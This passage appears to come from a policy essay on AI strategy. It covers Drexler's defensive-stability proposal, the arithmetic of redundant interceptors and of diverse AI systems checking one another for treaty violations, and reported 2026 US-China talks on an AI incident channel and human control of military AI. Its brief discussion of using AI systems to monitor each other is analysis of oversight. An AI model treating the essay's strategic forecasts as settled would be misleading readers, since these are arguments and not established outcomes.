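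Suppose each interceptor has an independent 80% chance of stopping a missile. If the defender sends one interceptor against each of 100 missiles, about 20 will get through. With five per missile, there is about a 3% chance that any will get through. But if the interceptors share a weakness, many missiles could get through.

Drexler also thinks rivals will remain very uncertain about who would win an AI arms race, or a war between two sides with advanced AI. They should therefore come to prefer a share of enormous new wealth to a gamble on dominance. For now, Drexler asks governments only to prepare detailed plans, so that they can switch to defence and verification quickly when the danger becomes obvious. The uncertainty has to last until then, and Drexler accepts that if one power became confident of winning, a rival might attack first.

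This plan conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies on states staying vulnerable to sabotage. The transition would also be dangerous, because a country that finished its defences first could attack with little fear of retaliation. Rivals would have to build in matching stages and check each stage before starting the next. Drexler thinks they could begin with imperfect inspection tools and gain confidence gradually, and suggests using diverse AI systems to check one another. If three independently designed tools each missed a fifth of hidden violations, and their errors were unrelated, fewer than one violation in a hundred would get past all three.

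Unlike the other arrangements, defensive stability would let several societies each think for a century without one having to guard all the others, which is a large advantage for the coalition. But, as with settled stars, strong defences would also protect abusive governments and make the first division of territory hard to change. Each society would still have to prevent its own citizens from creating a plague.

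### US-China talks in autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have only begun to discuss any of this. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In New York that September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out American export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

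Later that week, at Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up the alert channel and hold further talks by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them using different names, with an American statement referring to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a Chinese one to an "AI" dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither country committed to slowing AI development.

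At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

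The alert channel could make a standoff safer by stopping one government from mistaking an accident for sabotage. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The understanding on military decisions would be very hard to verify, since a drone that waits for an officer's approval can look the same as one that doesn't. That understanding also fits poorly with AI-enforced treaties, which need machines that refuse an officer's order to violate the treaty.

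Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Without them, it predicts, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Building such agencies and learning to trust their findings would probably take years. If an actor became dominant before then, its rivals would have no tested way to check its promises.
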